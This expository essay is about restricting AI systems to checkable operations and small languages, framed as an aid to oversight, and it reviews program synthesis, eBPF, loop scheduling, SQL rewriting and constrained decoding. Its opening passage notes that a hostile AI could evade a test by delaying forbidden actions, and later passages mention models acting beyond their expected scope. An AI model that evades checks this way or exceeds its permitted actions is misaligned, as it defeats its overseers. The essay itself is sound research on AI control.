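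Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarially built programs, not typical ones. Random instructions are a poor model of real software, so we can't conclude much from the percentages. We can conclude even less about an AI that wants to get past the test, since it could wait until step 129 before doing anything forbidden. An overseer who distrusts the AI therefore needs a sound list, even if it excludes some safe programs. Refusing the programs built to defeat such a list does the overseer little harm, because they are safe, a hostile AI gains nothing from the refusal, and hardly anyone needs a program that searches for its own certificate.

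An overseer can sometimes choose a rule that is easier to check. Pérez-Acle recommends asking for something the program visibly does, such as making an entry in an audit log before it writes any data. A short record of a run can show whether the program did this for a particular input, but no record of a run can show that the program will never misuse the data.

### Small languages for particular tasks

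Researchers in *program synthesis*, who build software that writes programs to meet a specification, have worked within limits like these for decades. They often choose a small language for one kind of task, partly so that the software has fewer programs to search through.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the language behind Flash Fill, which Microsoft later released as an Excel feature. A user types a few examples of the output they want, and the tool looks for a program that produces them. Programs in this language join pieces of text together. A piece can be a constant, part of the input or the result of a simple loop, and conditions let a program treat different inputs differently. For example, a program can turn "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z" into "15Z" by copying everything from the first number to the end.

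Gulwani's language finds places in the text by matching patterns, but it doesn't allow patterns of the form "this or that". Gulwani left these out because they would have kept the tool from listing the possible patterns efficiently, and recovered some of the lost expressive power by allowing conditions around the whole program. On more than 100 problems, the prototype took an average of less than a tenth of a second per problem.

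The language couldn't convert a date into a day of the week, because that requires knowledge of the calendar. It couldn't do arithmetic either, but a colleague used the tool to turn "Alpha 10 Beta 20 Charlie 30 Delta" into "10+20+30", and Excel could then calculate the sum. Another colleague used the tool to write more than 200 lines of source code, which compiled. An overseer who relies on a small language therefore also has to control what happens to its output, because other software may treat the text as a formula or a program.

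A small language also doesn't ensure that the program does what the user meant. One user wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. The tool found a program that selected addresses with at least six slashes, which gave the right answers because those happened to be the same pages. The program could have failed if someone had added another folder.

#### Counting the candidates

*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gave many of these methods a common form. The user supplies a logical specification and a *grammar*, a set of rules for building the allowed expressions. The tool must find an expression that follows the grammar and meets the specification on every input.

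In one example, the task is to find an expression that gives the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The grammar allows addition, subtraction, comparisons, if-then-else and the constants 0 and 1. Expressions with six parts all have the form "if _ [comparison] _ then _ else _". With three kinds of comparison and four choices for each blank (x, y, 0 or 1), there are 3 × 4⁴ = 768 of them. Allowing every constant from 0 to 99 would give 102 choices for each blank and about 325 million expressions.

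The tool doesn't have to send every expression to the verifier, which can be slow. When the verifier rejects a candidate, it supplies an input on which the candidate fails. The tool then skips any later expression that also fails on that input. In Alur and colleagues' example, the verifier saw five candidates:

| Candidate | Verifier's response, with inputs written as (x, y) |
|---|---|
| x | Wrong for (0, 1): gives 0, should give 1 |
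| y | Wrong for (1, 0): gives 0, should give 1 |
| 1 | Wrong for (0, 0): gives 1, should give 0 |
| x + y | Wrong for (1, 1): gives 2, should give 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | Correct for every input |

The tool generated about 200 expressions in total and needed to store only about 80.

A grammar that is too small may contain no solution. Suppose that f(x, y) must equal f(y, x) and must never be less than x. The larger of the two numbers meets this specification, but no expression built only from x, y, constants and addition does. Any such expression has the form ax + by + c, and the first condition requires a = b. The expression therefore equals c whenever y = −x, so it violates the second condition when x is also greater than c.

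When a confined AI fails at a task, it can be hard to tell whether its operations are insufficient or it just hasn't found the right combination. *Unrealizability Logic* (2022) proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a grammar lacks a solution, even when the grammar has no loops, unless the programs work with only finitely many values. But a tool described in *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) proved that 59 of 132 test problems had no solution, while existing solvers ran out of time on them. An overseer could use such a proof to decide when to add an operation, instead of letting the AI edit freely every time it gets stuck.

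#### Programs with holes

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes Sketch, a tool that fills in holes the programmer leaves in a mostly written program. An earlier system from the same line of research used behaviour-preserving rewrite rules, and only one of its authors could write anything complicated with it. Sketch instead searches freely for ways to fill the holes and uses a verifier to reject the wrong ones.

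The sketch `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)` has two holes for constants, each marked `??`. The symbol `~` swaps the 0s and 1s in a binary number, and `&` keeps a 1 only where both numbers have a 1. Filling the holes with 0 and 1 gives a fast way to find the rightmost 0 in x. For example, 10100111 produces 00001000, where the 1 marks the position of that 0. For eight-digit binary numbers, each hole has 256 possible values, so there are 65,536 ways to complete the sketch. None of them counts the 1s in x, so a programmer who wanted that would have to write a different sketch.

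Sketch is guaranteed in theory to find a correct completion if one exists. It avoids the limit on rewrite rules by accepting only *finite programs*, which have inputs of bounded size and always finish. This allows programs that multiply matrices of a fixed size but excludes those that search trees of arbitrary size. In one test, Sketch filled in the most complex part of an implementation of the AES encryption standard in about an hour. The guarantee covers only the sizes the tool has checked. Solar-Lezama and colleagues point out that one of their multiplication programs works for numbers of any length, but Sketch has proved it correct only for a small fixed length.

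### Safe programs that Linux rejects

Linux administrators routinely use a restricted language, eBPF, to add programs to the operating system's kernel for tasks such as handling network traffic. A mistake there could crash the whole machine, so a *verifier* examines each program before it runs. It follows the possible paths through the code and tracks what each value could be. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program uses memory correctly, finishes and meets several other conditions. Pérez-Acle gives eBPF as an example of a system that accepts only programs it can check, which excludes some safe ones.

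Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, studied 72 changes that developers made to safe programs because the verifier had rejected them. They found the changes by searching the histories of popular eBPF projects for verifier problems, so the number doesn't show how often such rejections happen.

In 27 cases, the developers had to split or simplify a program because it exceeded the verifier's limits. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), one limit is a million instructions for privileged users and 4,096 for others. When the verifier rejects a program for exceeding a limit, that shows only that the program was too large or complicated to check. BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, needed two programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven and limit the amount of data BMC could handle.

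In another 22 cases, developers changed their source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier accepted. One program from the networking project Cilium read a memory address from a field that the kernel declares as an ordinary 32-bit number. The compiler copied the address with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier then treated it as a plain number and did not allow the program to read memory with it. The developers had to write that step in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it.

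The error messages don't always help with such repairs. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the verifier reports the instruction where it stopped, but the cause is usually earlier in the program. An AI agent would have the same problem if a tool reported only that a precondition had failed.

Better analysis can let a verifier accept some safe programs it would otherwise reject. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the standard verifier rejected because of code that could never run. A more precise check accepted all five and gave the same verdicts as the standard verifier on 5,563 other tests. But improvements can introduce bugs that let unsafe programs through. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that the verifier's size and frequent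 changes make it increasingly hard to keep correct.

Proof-carrying code lets the kernel accept more programs without doing all the analysis itself. *Keel* (2026) reports that two projects of this kind let the kernel accept thousands of safe programs it had previously rejected. The kernel's safety then also depends on a proof checker, and Keel is a verified checker for that purpose.

eBPF is better evidence of what a restriction costs than of how well it would hold against a hostile AI. Jia and colleagues note that its safety checks mainly guard against programming errors, and that in practice the project no longer tries to support users without special privileges. The people who load eBPF programs already have control of the machine, so they have little reason to attack the verifier.

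## Measured cost when the meaning must stay the same: loops and database queries

An overseer may know from a proof that a restricted AI system can't produce some programs, but not how often it would have produced one without the restriction. Researchers can measure this by giving restricted and unrestricted systems the same job. Speeding up loops in numerical programs and speeding up database queries both suit this comparison well, because the results must stay the same while the running time falls, and engineers had drawn up lists of permitted changes long before language models arrived.

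Models that chose from a list of loop transformations did better than models that wrote the code themselves, but the database query systems with the best reported results let the model write the query. The loop experiment had much better controls, so its result deserves more weight.

### Choosing loop transformations

Numerical programs often spend most of their time in loops, and the same calculation can run much faster if the program goes through memory in a different order. This C code doubles every number in a table:

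```
for (j = 0; j < 1000; j++)
  for (i = 0; i < 1000; i++)
    B[i][j] = 2 * A[i][j];
```

C stores each row's numbers next to each other, and the processor fetches memory in blocks of neighbouring items. This code works down the columns, so it uses one number from a block, then jumps to another row. *Loop interchange* swaps the first two lines. The program then does the same million multiplications row by row and uses every number in a block before moving on. *Tiling* divides the table into small squares, such as 32 by 32, and finishes one square before starting the next. This helps when a calculation needs the same numbers several times.

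Interchange is safe here because no multiplication uses the result of another. It wouldn't be safe in this loop:

```
for (i = 1; i < 1000; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < 999; j++)
    A[i][j] = A[i-1][j+1] + 1;
```

Each step reads a number from the row above, one column to the right. The program as written goes row by row, so it has already finished that row. After an interchange, it would go column by column and read most of these numbers before updating them.

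Compilers find such problems through *dependence analysis*. For each value, the compiler calculates the distance from the step that writes it to the step that reads it, listing the outer loop first. Here the distance is (1, −1), because the reading step comes one row later and one column earlier. A new order is legal if the first non-zero number in every pair is positive, since the program still writes each value before reading it. Interchange turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so the compiler does not apply it.

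Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi (2025), in *Agentic Auto-Scheduling*, gave language models control of these choices through a system called COMPILOT. The model sees a set of nested loops and their current running time. It can then request any combination of nine transformations. Besides interchange and two kinds of tiling, they include merging two loops, running a loop's repetitions in parallel, and reversing a loop's direction. Each attempt has four steps:

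1. The model writes a line such as `comp01.Interchange(L0,L1)+comp01.Parallelize(L0)`. This swaps the two outermost loops around one calculation and divides the new outer loop among the processors.
2. A simple filter rejects commands that are malformed or don't fit the code, such as an interchange of two loops with other instructions between them.
3. A compiler called Tiramisu tests whether the whole sequence is legal. If so, it generates the new code.
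4. COMPILOT runs the code and tells the model how much faster or slower it was, or why the request failed. The model then tries again.

Merouani and colleagues tested COMPILOT on PolyBench, a collection of 30 numerical programs, with five sizes of data for each. They ran the system 40 times on each of the 150 combinations and let the model try 30 sequences per run. A typical run made the code 2.66 times as fast. A user who ran the system five times and kept the best result could expect 3.54 times. (Both figures are geometric means, a kind of average suited to ratios.)

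The gains varied widely. The typical speedup was at least 1.24 times in half of the 150 cases and above 23 times in the top tenth. The largest speedup was 339 times, for a program that calculates correlations. The model spread that program's work across a machine with 48 processor threads.

Of the model's proposals, 36.1% could run, 31.4% were invalid commands, and 32.5% were valid commands that would have broken a dependence. The rejected proposals wasted time but did not produce a wrong program, provided that Tiramisu's analysis was correct. The model seems to have learned from the refusals, because illegal requests made up nearly 60% of first attempts and became less common later in a run. When Merouani and colleagues withheld the outcome of each attempt from the model, the typical speedup fell from 2.66 to 2.01 times.

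Pluto is an established optimiser that uses no language model. The best of five COMPILOT runs produced code 2.94 times as fast as Pluto's on average. Much of that lead came from small problems, where Pluto often made the code slower. If a user kept the original code whenever Pluto slowed it down, COMPILOT's average lead would shrink to 1.78 times. Pluto produced faster code than COMPILOT on the largest problems.

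### Letting the same models write the C code

Comparing COMPILOT with Pluto reveals little about the effect of the restriction, since Pluto also applies only legal transformations. Merouani and colleagues therefore built a second version of COMPILOT in which the model rewrote the C code itself. They kept the same programs and the same iterative feedback from measured running times, and tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

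Tiramisu's legality test doesn't apply to code that a model writes freely, so the second version ran each program on PolyBench's standard input and accepted it if the output matched the original program's. After 25 attempts, its speedups were 14–16% lower than the restricted version's with both models. It also used about 5.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for), because a full program is much longer than a line of commands.

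The bigger difference was in correctness. When Merouani and colleagues used random inputs to retest the versions that had passed the output test, 17.9% gave wrong answers. Among the versions faster than the original, which are the ones a user would want to keep, 17.6% were wrong. The speed comparison seems to include these faulty programs, so it probably makes free-form writing look better than it is.

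This is good evidence that the restriction helped, because most other conditions stayed the same. But it doesn't show that free-form writing has to be slower, since a model that writes C can in principle produce any program that Tiramisu can, and many others. The 14–16% gap reflects how hard the task was for these two models. Both are now several generations old, as are the others that Merouani and colleagues tried as choosers, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3. A current model might close the speed gap or reverse it. It would presumably make fewer errors too, but an output test would still miss some of them.

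#### Where the nine transformations fell short

On three of the 30 programs, cholesky, durbin and ludcmp, COMPILOT achieved almost no speedup at any size. Fewer than 5% of the model's proposals for them could run, and most of the rest were illegal. In cholesky, for example, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones, each number calculated depends on many earlier ones. Merouani and colleagues suspect that the model needed other operations, such as dividing one loop into two.

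Pluto did better than COMPILOT on cholesky and on lu, a similar program. Merouani and colleagues attribute this to Pluto's richer set of transformations. So at least part of the loss came from limiting the model to these nine operations. An overseer could recover some of it by adding operations with their own legality tests, without letting the model write code.

### A rule for rewriting queries

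A database query describes the data that someone wants, usually in a language called SQL, and the database works out how to find it. Two queries that always return the same data can take very different times, so databases apply rules that replace one form with a faster one. Suppose that the billing database stores invoices and customers in separate tables, and someone asks for the invoices of all customers numbered above 9000:

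```
SELECT * FROM invoices
JOIN customers ON invoices.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.id > 9000
```

`JOIN` pairs each invoice with the customer who has the matching number. A standard rule adds one more condition to the end:

```
AND invoices.customer_id > 9000
```

The numbers in each pair are equal, so the new condition cannot remove anything from the answer, but it lets the database discard most of the invoices before matching them to customers. *ReSequel* (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2026) gives a general form of this rule and notes that modern databases contain hundreds or thousands of others.

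Rewrite rules can have preconditions too. Ke, Li and Li (2026), in *Logos*, describe a change to the forum software Discourse. The original query selects active users whose ID numbers appear in a list of a group's members. The new one joins the table of users to the list. If a user appeared in the list twice, the join would return that user twice, but the original query would return them once. The change is safe only because the database forbids duplicate memberships.

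In LLM-R2 and R-Bot, a language model chooses which rules like these to apply and in what order, and Apache Calcite, a widely used open-source library, rewrites the query. Experts wrote most of Calcite's rules, and nobody has proved the whole library correct. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers found bugs in Calcite and in the database MySQL that rewrote queries into ones that return different answers.

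Four other systems let the model write the new query. They are ReSequel; QUITE, by Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *QUITE*; LITHE, by Dharwada, Devrani and colleagues (2025), in *Query Rewriting via LLMs*; and LASER, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*. They use different models and very different checks:

| System | Models | Check on each new query |
|---|---|---|
| QUITE | DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | An equivalence prover, then a language model's opinion if the prover can't decide |
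| LITHE | GPT-4o | An equivalence prover, then a comparison of results on small samples of the data |
| LASER | Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, trained for this task | The database confirms that it can process the query |
| ReSequel | Gemini 2.5 Pro or OSS-120B | A comparison of results on samples of the data |

### Which systems made queries faster

Song and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched comparison on three collections of test queries. TPC-H and DSB imitate business analysis, while the third consists of queries from Calcite's own tests. Their results include rule selectors and free-form systems that use the same model, DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the average time per query in seconds:

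| Method | TPC-H | DSB | Calcite queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original queries | 69.84 | 32.62 | 23.88 |
| LLM-R2: model chooses rules | 56.73 | 9.16 | 16.90 |
| R-Bot: model chooses rules | 33.70 | 21.21 | 22.71 |
| Single agent: model writes query | 42.79 | 13.53 | 15.18 |
| QUITE: models write query | 26.06 | 6.08 | 10.00 |

QUITE was the fastest on all three collections. Unlike the rule selectors, it normally also gives the database instructions on how to run each query. The table leaves out the effect of these instructions, which improved the averages by less than 4%. A rewrite that gave different results was counted as taking as long as the original query, so no system gained from wrong answers. QUITE cut the running time by at least 10% for 32% to 38% of the queries in each collection.

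The single agent's results make the advantage of free-form writing look less certain. That agent could consult database statistics and use QUITE's correction tool, yet R-Bot beat it on TPC-H and LLM-R2 beat it on DSB. The difference was larger with GPT-4o. On DSB, the free-form agent averaged 33.44 seconds, slightly slower than the original queries, while LLM-R2 averaged 10.53 seconds.

Much of QUITE's lead therefore comes from the system around the model that writes the queries. That system divides the work among several agents, draws on a collection of expert advice, and uses the database's cost estimates to revise queries. The lead also depends heavily on the choice of model. When Song and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-4o, QUITE's average time on DSB rose from 6.08 to 31.38 seconds, much longer than LLM-R2's average with any model they tried.

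Li and colleagues found a clearer advantage for free-form writing. DeepSeek-R1 on its own beat both rule selectors, which used the same model, on four of five collections. LLM-R2 was ahead again on the fifth, DSB. On TPC-DS, another business benchmark, the average query time fell from 49.00 seconds to 26.87 when the model wrote the queries, but only to about 45 when it chose rules. The two studies' results differ on TPC-H, where Li and colleagues found the free-form model slightly ahead of R-Bot.

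The largest gap was on Li and colleagues' own collection, where DeepSeek-R1 reduced the average time from 69.73 seconds to 13.40, while the best rule selector reduced it only to 51.09. They generated these queries to be slow and complicated, so there was unusual room for improvement. LASER also had an advantage there because it trained on queries from the same generator, but that doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's lead.

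#### Changes that no rule expressed

One query in Song and colleagues' paper calculates the total of all employees' salaries. It counts how many employees earn each salary, multiplies each salary by its count, and adds up the results through an unnecessary join. The rule-based rewrite changed a few internal names but left the query's structure as it was. A person who recognised that the query only calculates a total could replace it with a single sum, which ran 2.17 times as fast.

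LITHE made a similar change to a query that compares morning and evening sales. The original query searches the data once for each period. GPT-4o wrote a version that collects all the relevant sales in one pass and counts the two periods separately. Dharwada and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this change into a general rule, because the same opportunity can arise in many combinations.

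On 88 slow TPC-DS queries, LITHE found 26 rewrites that were at least 1.5 times as fast by the database's estimate, while a group of existing methods found 13. Across the queries where LITHE or the existing methods reached that threshold, the measured speedup in running time averaged 18.4 times for LITHE and 6 times for the existing methods.

The existing methods used as a baseline were two rule-based systems (one of them LLM-R2), a free-form system and a plain request to GPT-4o. For each query, Dharwada and colleagues kept the best rewrite that any of these methods produced, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. It does show that the two rule-based systems together found at most 13 of these rewrites.

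The 18.4 figure also applies to PostgreSQL, a free database. On two commercial databases, the average speedups were 1.5 and 2.4 times, and a few rewrites made queries slower. The better a database's own optimiser is, the less an outside system can improve.

#### How far to trust the comparisons

All these figures for LLM-R2 and R-Bot come from researchers proposing a rival system, and they vary widely. R-Bot cut the average time on DSB by about a third in Song and colleagues' tests, but in Fathollahzadeh and colleagues' tests it changed only 5% of the DSB queries and none in a large collection of real business queries. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues used different models and ten times as much data, and they attribute differences from previously published results to the models. LLM-R2 changed 95% of the TPC-H queries and 61% of the DSB queries.

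ReSequel changed every query in every collection, but on TPC-H it made the whole set only 1.14 times as fast as PostgreSQL alone. It also achieved little on the business queries on which R-Bot had failed.

ReSequel's model can also do more than rewrite queries. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues list suggestions that include creating an *index* (a lookup table that speeds up searches), adding a new function to the database and switching off one of its methods for joining tables. Some of these changes could make other queries faster or slower. They make it harder to attribute ReSequel's speed to better queries, and they would worry an overseer who thought the AI could only rewrite queries. A rule selector can't create an index unless somebody adds that action to its list of rules.

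### How many rewrites were wrong

The free-form systems made more mistakes before checking than appear in their final results. Fathollahzadeh and colleagues asked for 20 new versions of each of six TPC-H queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 of the 120 versions failed the comparison on sample data, and with OSS-120B, 50 failed. ReSequel's handling of the queries, rather than the models, caused some of these failures.

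QUITE's final queries gave the same results as the originals in 100% of cases on TPC-H, 96.8% on DSB and 98.3% on the Calcite queries. On DSB, 5 of its 156 rewrites were wrong, and 11 were wrong when Song and colleagues removed the correction tool. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o on its own gave matching results for only 48% of the DSB queries. The match rate for LASER's larger model ranged from 75% to 100%.

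The rule selectors should have come close to 100%, since Calcite's rules are supposed to preserve the answer, but Li and colleagues report between 38% and 95%. They say that a limited set of rules can't handle such complicated queries. This is unconvincing, because a system with no suitable rule could return the original query. Errors in translating queries into Calcite's format and back seem a more likely cause, and bugs in the rules are also possible. If translation is to blame, the translation code belongs in the trusted base as much as the rules do.

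Comparing results can also mislead, because queries with different meanings may return the same results on the test data, and equivalent queries may return different results if SQL leaves a choice open. The Discourse query, for example, returns at most 20 users but doesn't specify an order. If 21 users qualify, the database can leave out any one of them, so the old and new queries may return different sets of users even though both are correct.

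#### What equivalence checkers can decide

Ding and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. Developers therefore have to choose which kind of mistake to avoid. Sound provers such as QED and SQLSolver avoid approving wrong rewrites, but they fail to approve many correct ones.

These provers could decide few of the free-form rewrites. QED proved 9 of LITHE's 26 best rewrites. Dharwada and colleagues accepted the other 17 after comparing results on samples and on the full database, then checking by hand. SQLSolver proved 27% of ReSequel's rewrites for TPC-H, 7–8% in two other collections and none in the remaining five, though it spent four days on one of those five.

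Ding and colleagues built a checker called SQLUTION that looks instead for counterexamples, which are small tables on which two queries give different answers. It handled all 997 query pairs in their test, including 271 that were not equivalent. If it finds no counterexample, the queries could still differ on larger tables, so it can reject wrong rewrites but can't guarantee that the rest are right.

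Logos, a system by Ke and colleagues, proves much more than the earlier provers. Like Trivet, the system for compiler changes, it has a language model (GPT-5.6 Sol) prove or refute equivalence, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the result.

Its main advance concerns order. Many provers treat the result of a query as a collection of rows in no particular order, which makes proofs easier. That fails when a later step depends on the order, as "take the first 20" does. Logos instead considers every list of rows that SQL allows. For the Discourse query, the proof goes as follows:

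1. Before the limit applies, both queries produce the same rows, each the same number of times. This is where the proof uses the ban on duplicate memberships.
2. Neither query has fixed an order yet, so every ordering of those rows is possible for both.
3. The two queries therefore allow exactly the same set of lists.
4. Taking the first 20 rows of each list leaves the same set of possible answers on both sides.

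In a test on 389 pairs of queries, Logos reached a proved verdict on 86.9%. SQLSolver did so on 64.0%, QED on 54.8%, and Cosette, an older prover, on 12.9%. On the 104 pairs where order might matter, Logos decided 73.1% and SQLSolver 41.3%.

Logos took a median of about an hour for each pair it solved, compared with less than two seconds for SQLSolver. The model spent most of that time searching for a proof. About 95% of the drafts it submitted to Rocq didn't compile.

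Ke and colleagues drew their pairs from optimiser tests, benchmark variants and changes programmers had made to real applications. They didn't include rewrites from systems such as LITHE or QUITE, so Logos might decide a smaller share of those. They produced 59 of the pairs by having R-Bot's Calcite engine apply a single rewrite to a benchmark query, and Logos decided 40 of them. Checking the result can therefore fail even when a standard rule produced the change.

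### Why the restriction helped in one field and not the other

The loop transformations were unusually well suited to the test. Researchers use PolyBench to evaluate compilers like Tiramisu, so dependence analysis can handle the benchmark's loops. Programs with less regular loops might favour free-form writing more. The nine transformations also combine easily, so a model can build long sequences from them.

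Calcite's rules are harder to combine. Each matches a particular pattern, and Fathollahzadeh and colleagues note that a small difference in how a query is written can stop a rule from applying. One rule may also destroy the pattern that another needs. The ideas behind the rules still seem useful. In a test on queries about films, ReSequel was 5.64 times as fast as PostgreSQL. When Fathollahzadeh and colleagues gave ReSequel's model only Calcite's rules as written advice and let it write the queries, it was still 4.4 times as fast as PostgreSQL. This suggests that much of the speed rule selectors lose is due to rigid matching, which better tools could improve, and less of it to a lack of rules.

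The studies also set different standards of proof. In the loop experiment, the restricted system's output was formally checked, while the free-form system's output was only tested. The free-form system was also slower and less reliable. The query systems are compared mainly on speed, and most of their rewrites have passed only tests. An overseer who accepted only rewrites that QED had proved would have to reject 17 of LITHE's 26 best. The remaining 9 are fewer than the 13 that the older methods found, although nobody had proved all of those either.

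In both fields, the effect of the restriction depends on the model's skill. Choosing from a list prevents some of a weaker model's mistakes, which may be why GPT-4o did better with LLM-R2 than on its own in Song and colleagues' DSB test. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and can find changes that aren't on the list, so the restriction limits it more. None of these comparisons used a model from late 2026. Newer models would probably strengthen the case for free-form writing, especially if they also make proofs easier to produce.

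Some queries are slow enough to justify even an hour per proof. One of the TPC-DS queries in Dharwada and colleagues' test took nearly two hours to run, and LITHE's version took three minutes. If Logos could prove the two equivalent in its typical time, the first run of the new query would save more time than the proof took. For a ten-second query that people run only occasionally, a rule that somebody has already proved makes more sense.

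## Measured cost of restricting how a model edits and answers

The loop transformations and query rules limited what each change could do. Many AI systems use a looser restriction that fixes only the form of what a model writes. For example, an agent may have to name the function it wants to change or give its answer in a set layout. Restrictions like these guarantee at most that the result parses or type-checks, so an overseer learns little from them about what the code does. But researchers have tried them on many models, and the results help show when a restriction makes a model less capable.

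### Editing functions by name

Most coding agents edit files as plain text. To change a line, the model copies the old text and supplies the new. The edit fails if the copy has a space in the wrong place or if the same text appears twice in the file. CODESTRUCT, the interface by Kim and colleagues that rejects edits with syntax errors, works instead on the *syntax tree*, which represents a file as nested parts such as classes and functions. It gives the agent two operations:

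- `readCode` returns the whole of a function or class that the agent names, such as `Invoice.total`. If the agent gives no name and the file is large, it returns a list of what the file contains.
- `editCode` replaces a named part, removes it, or inserts code after it. The tool finds the part in the tree, indents the new code to match and parses the result. If it finds a syntax error, it leaves the file unchanged and returns an error.

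Kim and colleagues compared this interface with ordinary text editing on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Model | Text editing | CODESTRUCT | Change in tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% | −19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% | −31.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% | +40.8% |
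| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% | −12.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% | −17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% | −38.3% |

GPT-5-nano gained by far the most. With text editing, it submitted no change for 46.6% of the problems, and CODESTRUCT cut this to 7.2%. Four other models gained between 1.2 and 5.0 percentage points, and Qwen3-8B lost slightly. A gain of 1.2 points is six problems out of 500, which could be chance. On a second benchmark with 135 tasks, four of the six models gained 0.8 points, which is one task.

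The three most capable models made 76–88% fewer failed edits with CODESTRUCT but solved only a few more problems. They could presumably recover from most failed edits anyway, so the better interface mainly saved them work.

According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of ability, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the comparison between the two interfaces less than the scores themselves, because both were tested on the same problems.

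The replacement code is still free-form, so `editCode` would accept a version of `total` that also sends every invoice to an outside server. The experiment therefore shows that agents can work well through named operations, but not that they can work well through operations with known effects.

### One token at a time

Software can also restrict a model as it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the software picks one. In *constrained decoding*, the software first rules out every token that could not lead to a valid output. AI companies use this method to ensure that a model's tool requests have the right fields, so if it makes models less capable, agents limited to typed operations may be less capable too.

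Here is a small grammar for rename requests:

```
request  →  rename( name , name )
name     →  calc  |  total  |  tax
```

Suppose that each name is a single token and the model has written `rename(`. It gives `the` a probability of 50%, `calc` 40%, `total` 8% and `tax` 2%, perhaps because it was about to write "the function calc". The grammar allows only the three names, whose probabilities add up to 50%. The decoder removes `the` and divides the other probabilities by 0.5, so `calc` now has 80%, `total` 16% and `tax` 4%. If Z is the total probability of the valid tokens, the new probability of a token t is:

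**p′(t) = p(t) / Z if t is valid, and 0 otherwise**

After the first name, the grammar allows only a comma, so the decoder writes one even if the model gave it a low probability. The finished request always parses, but it may still call the wrong function.

### Grammars that leave no room for working

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a very tight grammar can stop a model from solving problems it could otherwise solve. One of their examples amounts to asking whether a driver can get from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. Suppose the grammar allows only the answers 1 and 0. The argument then goes as follows:

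1. The model has to answer with its first token, so it runs its neural network only once.
2. The network has a fixed number of layers. A single run can therefore perform only a fixed number of calculations one after another, however large the map is.
3. Most complexity theorists believe that no method with this limit can solve the street problem on every map.
4. If they are right, no model of this kind can always answer correctly under the grammar.

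Without the grammar, a model could list the junctions one street away, then those two streets away, and so on. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next run of the network, so a longer text allows a longer calculation. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a grammar that lets the model write out its working before the answer can avoid the loss entirely.

The first theorem covers only grammars with a finite number of possible outputs. It also has little bearing on a model that reasons before the constraint takes effect, as the strongest current models can.

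Banerjee and colleagues' system, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces the symbol `<<`, then enforces the grammar until it produces `>>`. They tested nine models on word problems whose answers are formulas. With every model, CRANE was 2 to 10 points more accurate than the best of three alternatives. Two alternatives asked for an answer without any working, one with the grammar and one without. Between these two, the grammar reduced accuracy for only one of the nine models, by one point, so most of the loss of accuracy came from leaving out the working.

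### Losses in small models

The strongest evidence of harm comes from models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on simple puzzles. The models had to answer in JSON, a common format for passing labelled data between programs. In one version, JSON was requested only in the prompt. In the other, the decoder enforced a *schema*, a description of the required fields, which had room for the answer but not for reasoning.

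Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The practical loss was smaller, because many of the correct answers produced without enforcement were in broken JSON. If we count only answers that other software could use, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the schema, but a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, lost 15.3 points even when only usable answers were counted.

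Ray's second test is closer to what an agent does. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Its JSON was always valid, whether or not the decoder enforced the schema, but only 48.0% of the entries were correct with enforcement, compared with 91.5% without it. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, only the meeting length was wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became an entry for 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted it, since the schema required only that the length be a positive whole number.

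This kind of failure matters for typed operations in general because broken JSON causes an error that someone can notice, while a valid request with the wrong number goes through. An overseer who measures success by the share of valid requests could conclude that an agent had improved when it had become less reliable.

### The prompt and the constraint

An October 2026 study reaches a much more favourable conclusion. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and argue that earlier comparisons often changed the prompt and the expected format along with the decoder. They separate three kinds of constraint:

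- A *format constraint* fixes the layout, such as JSON with an "answer" field.
- A *validity constraint* also rules out answers that cannot be right, such as a negative number of apples.
- A *reasoning constraint* controls how the model works towards the answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

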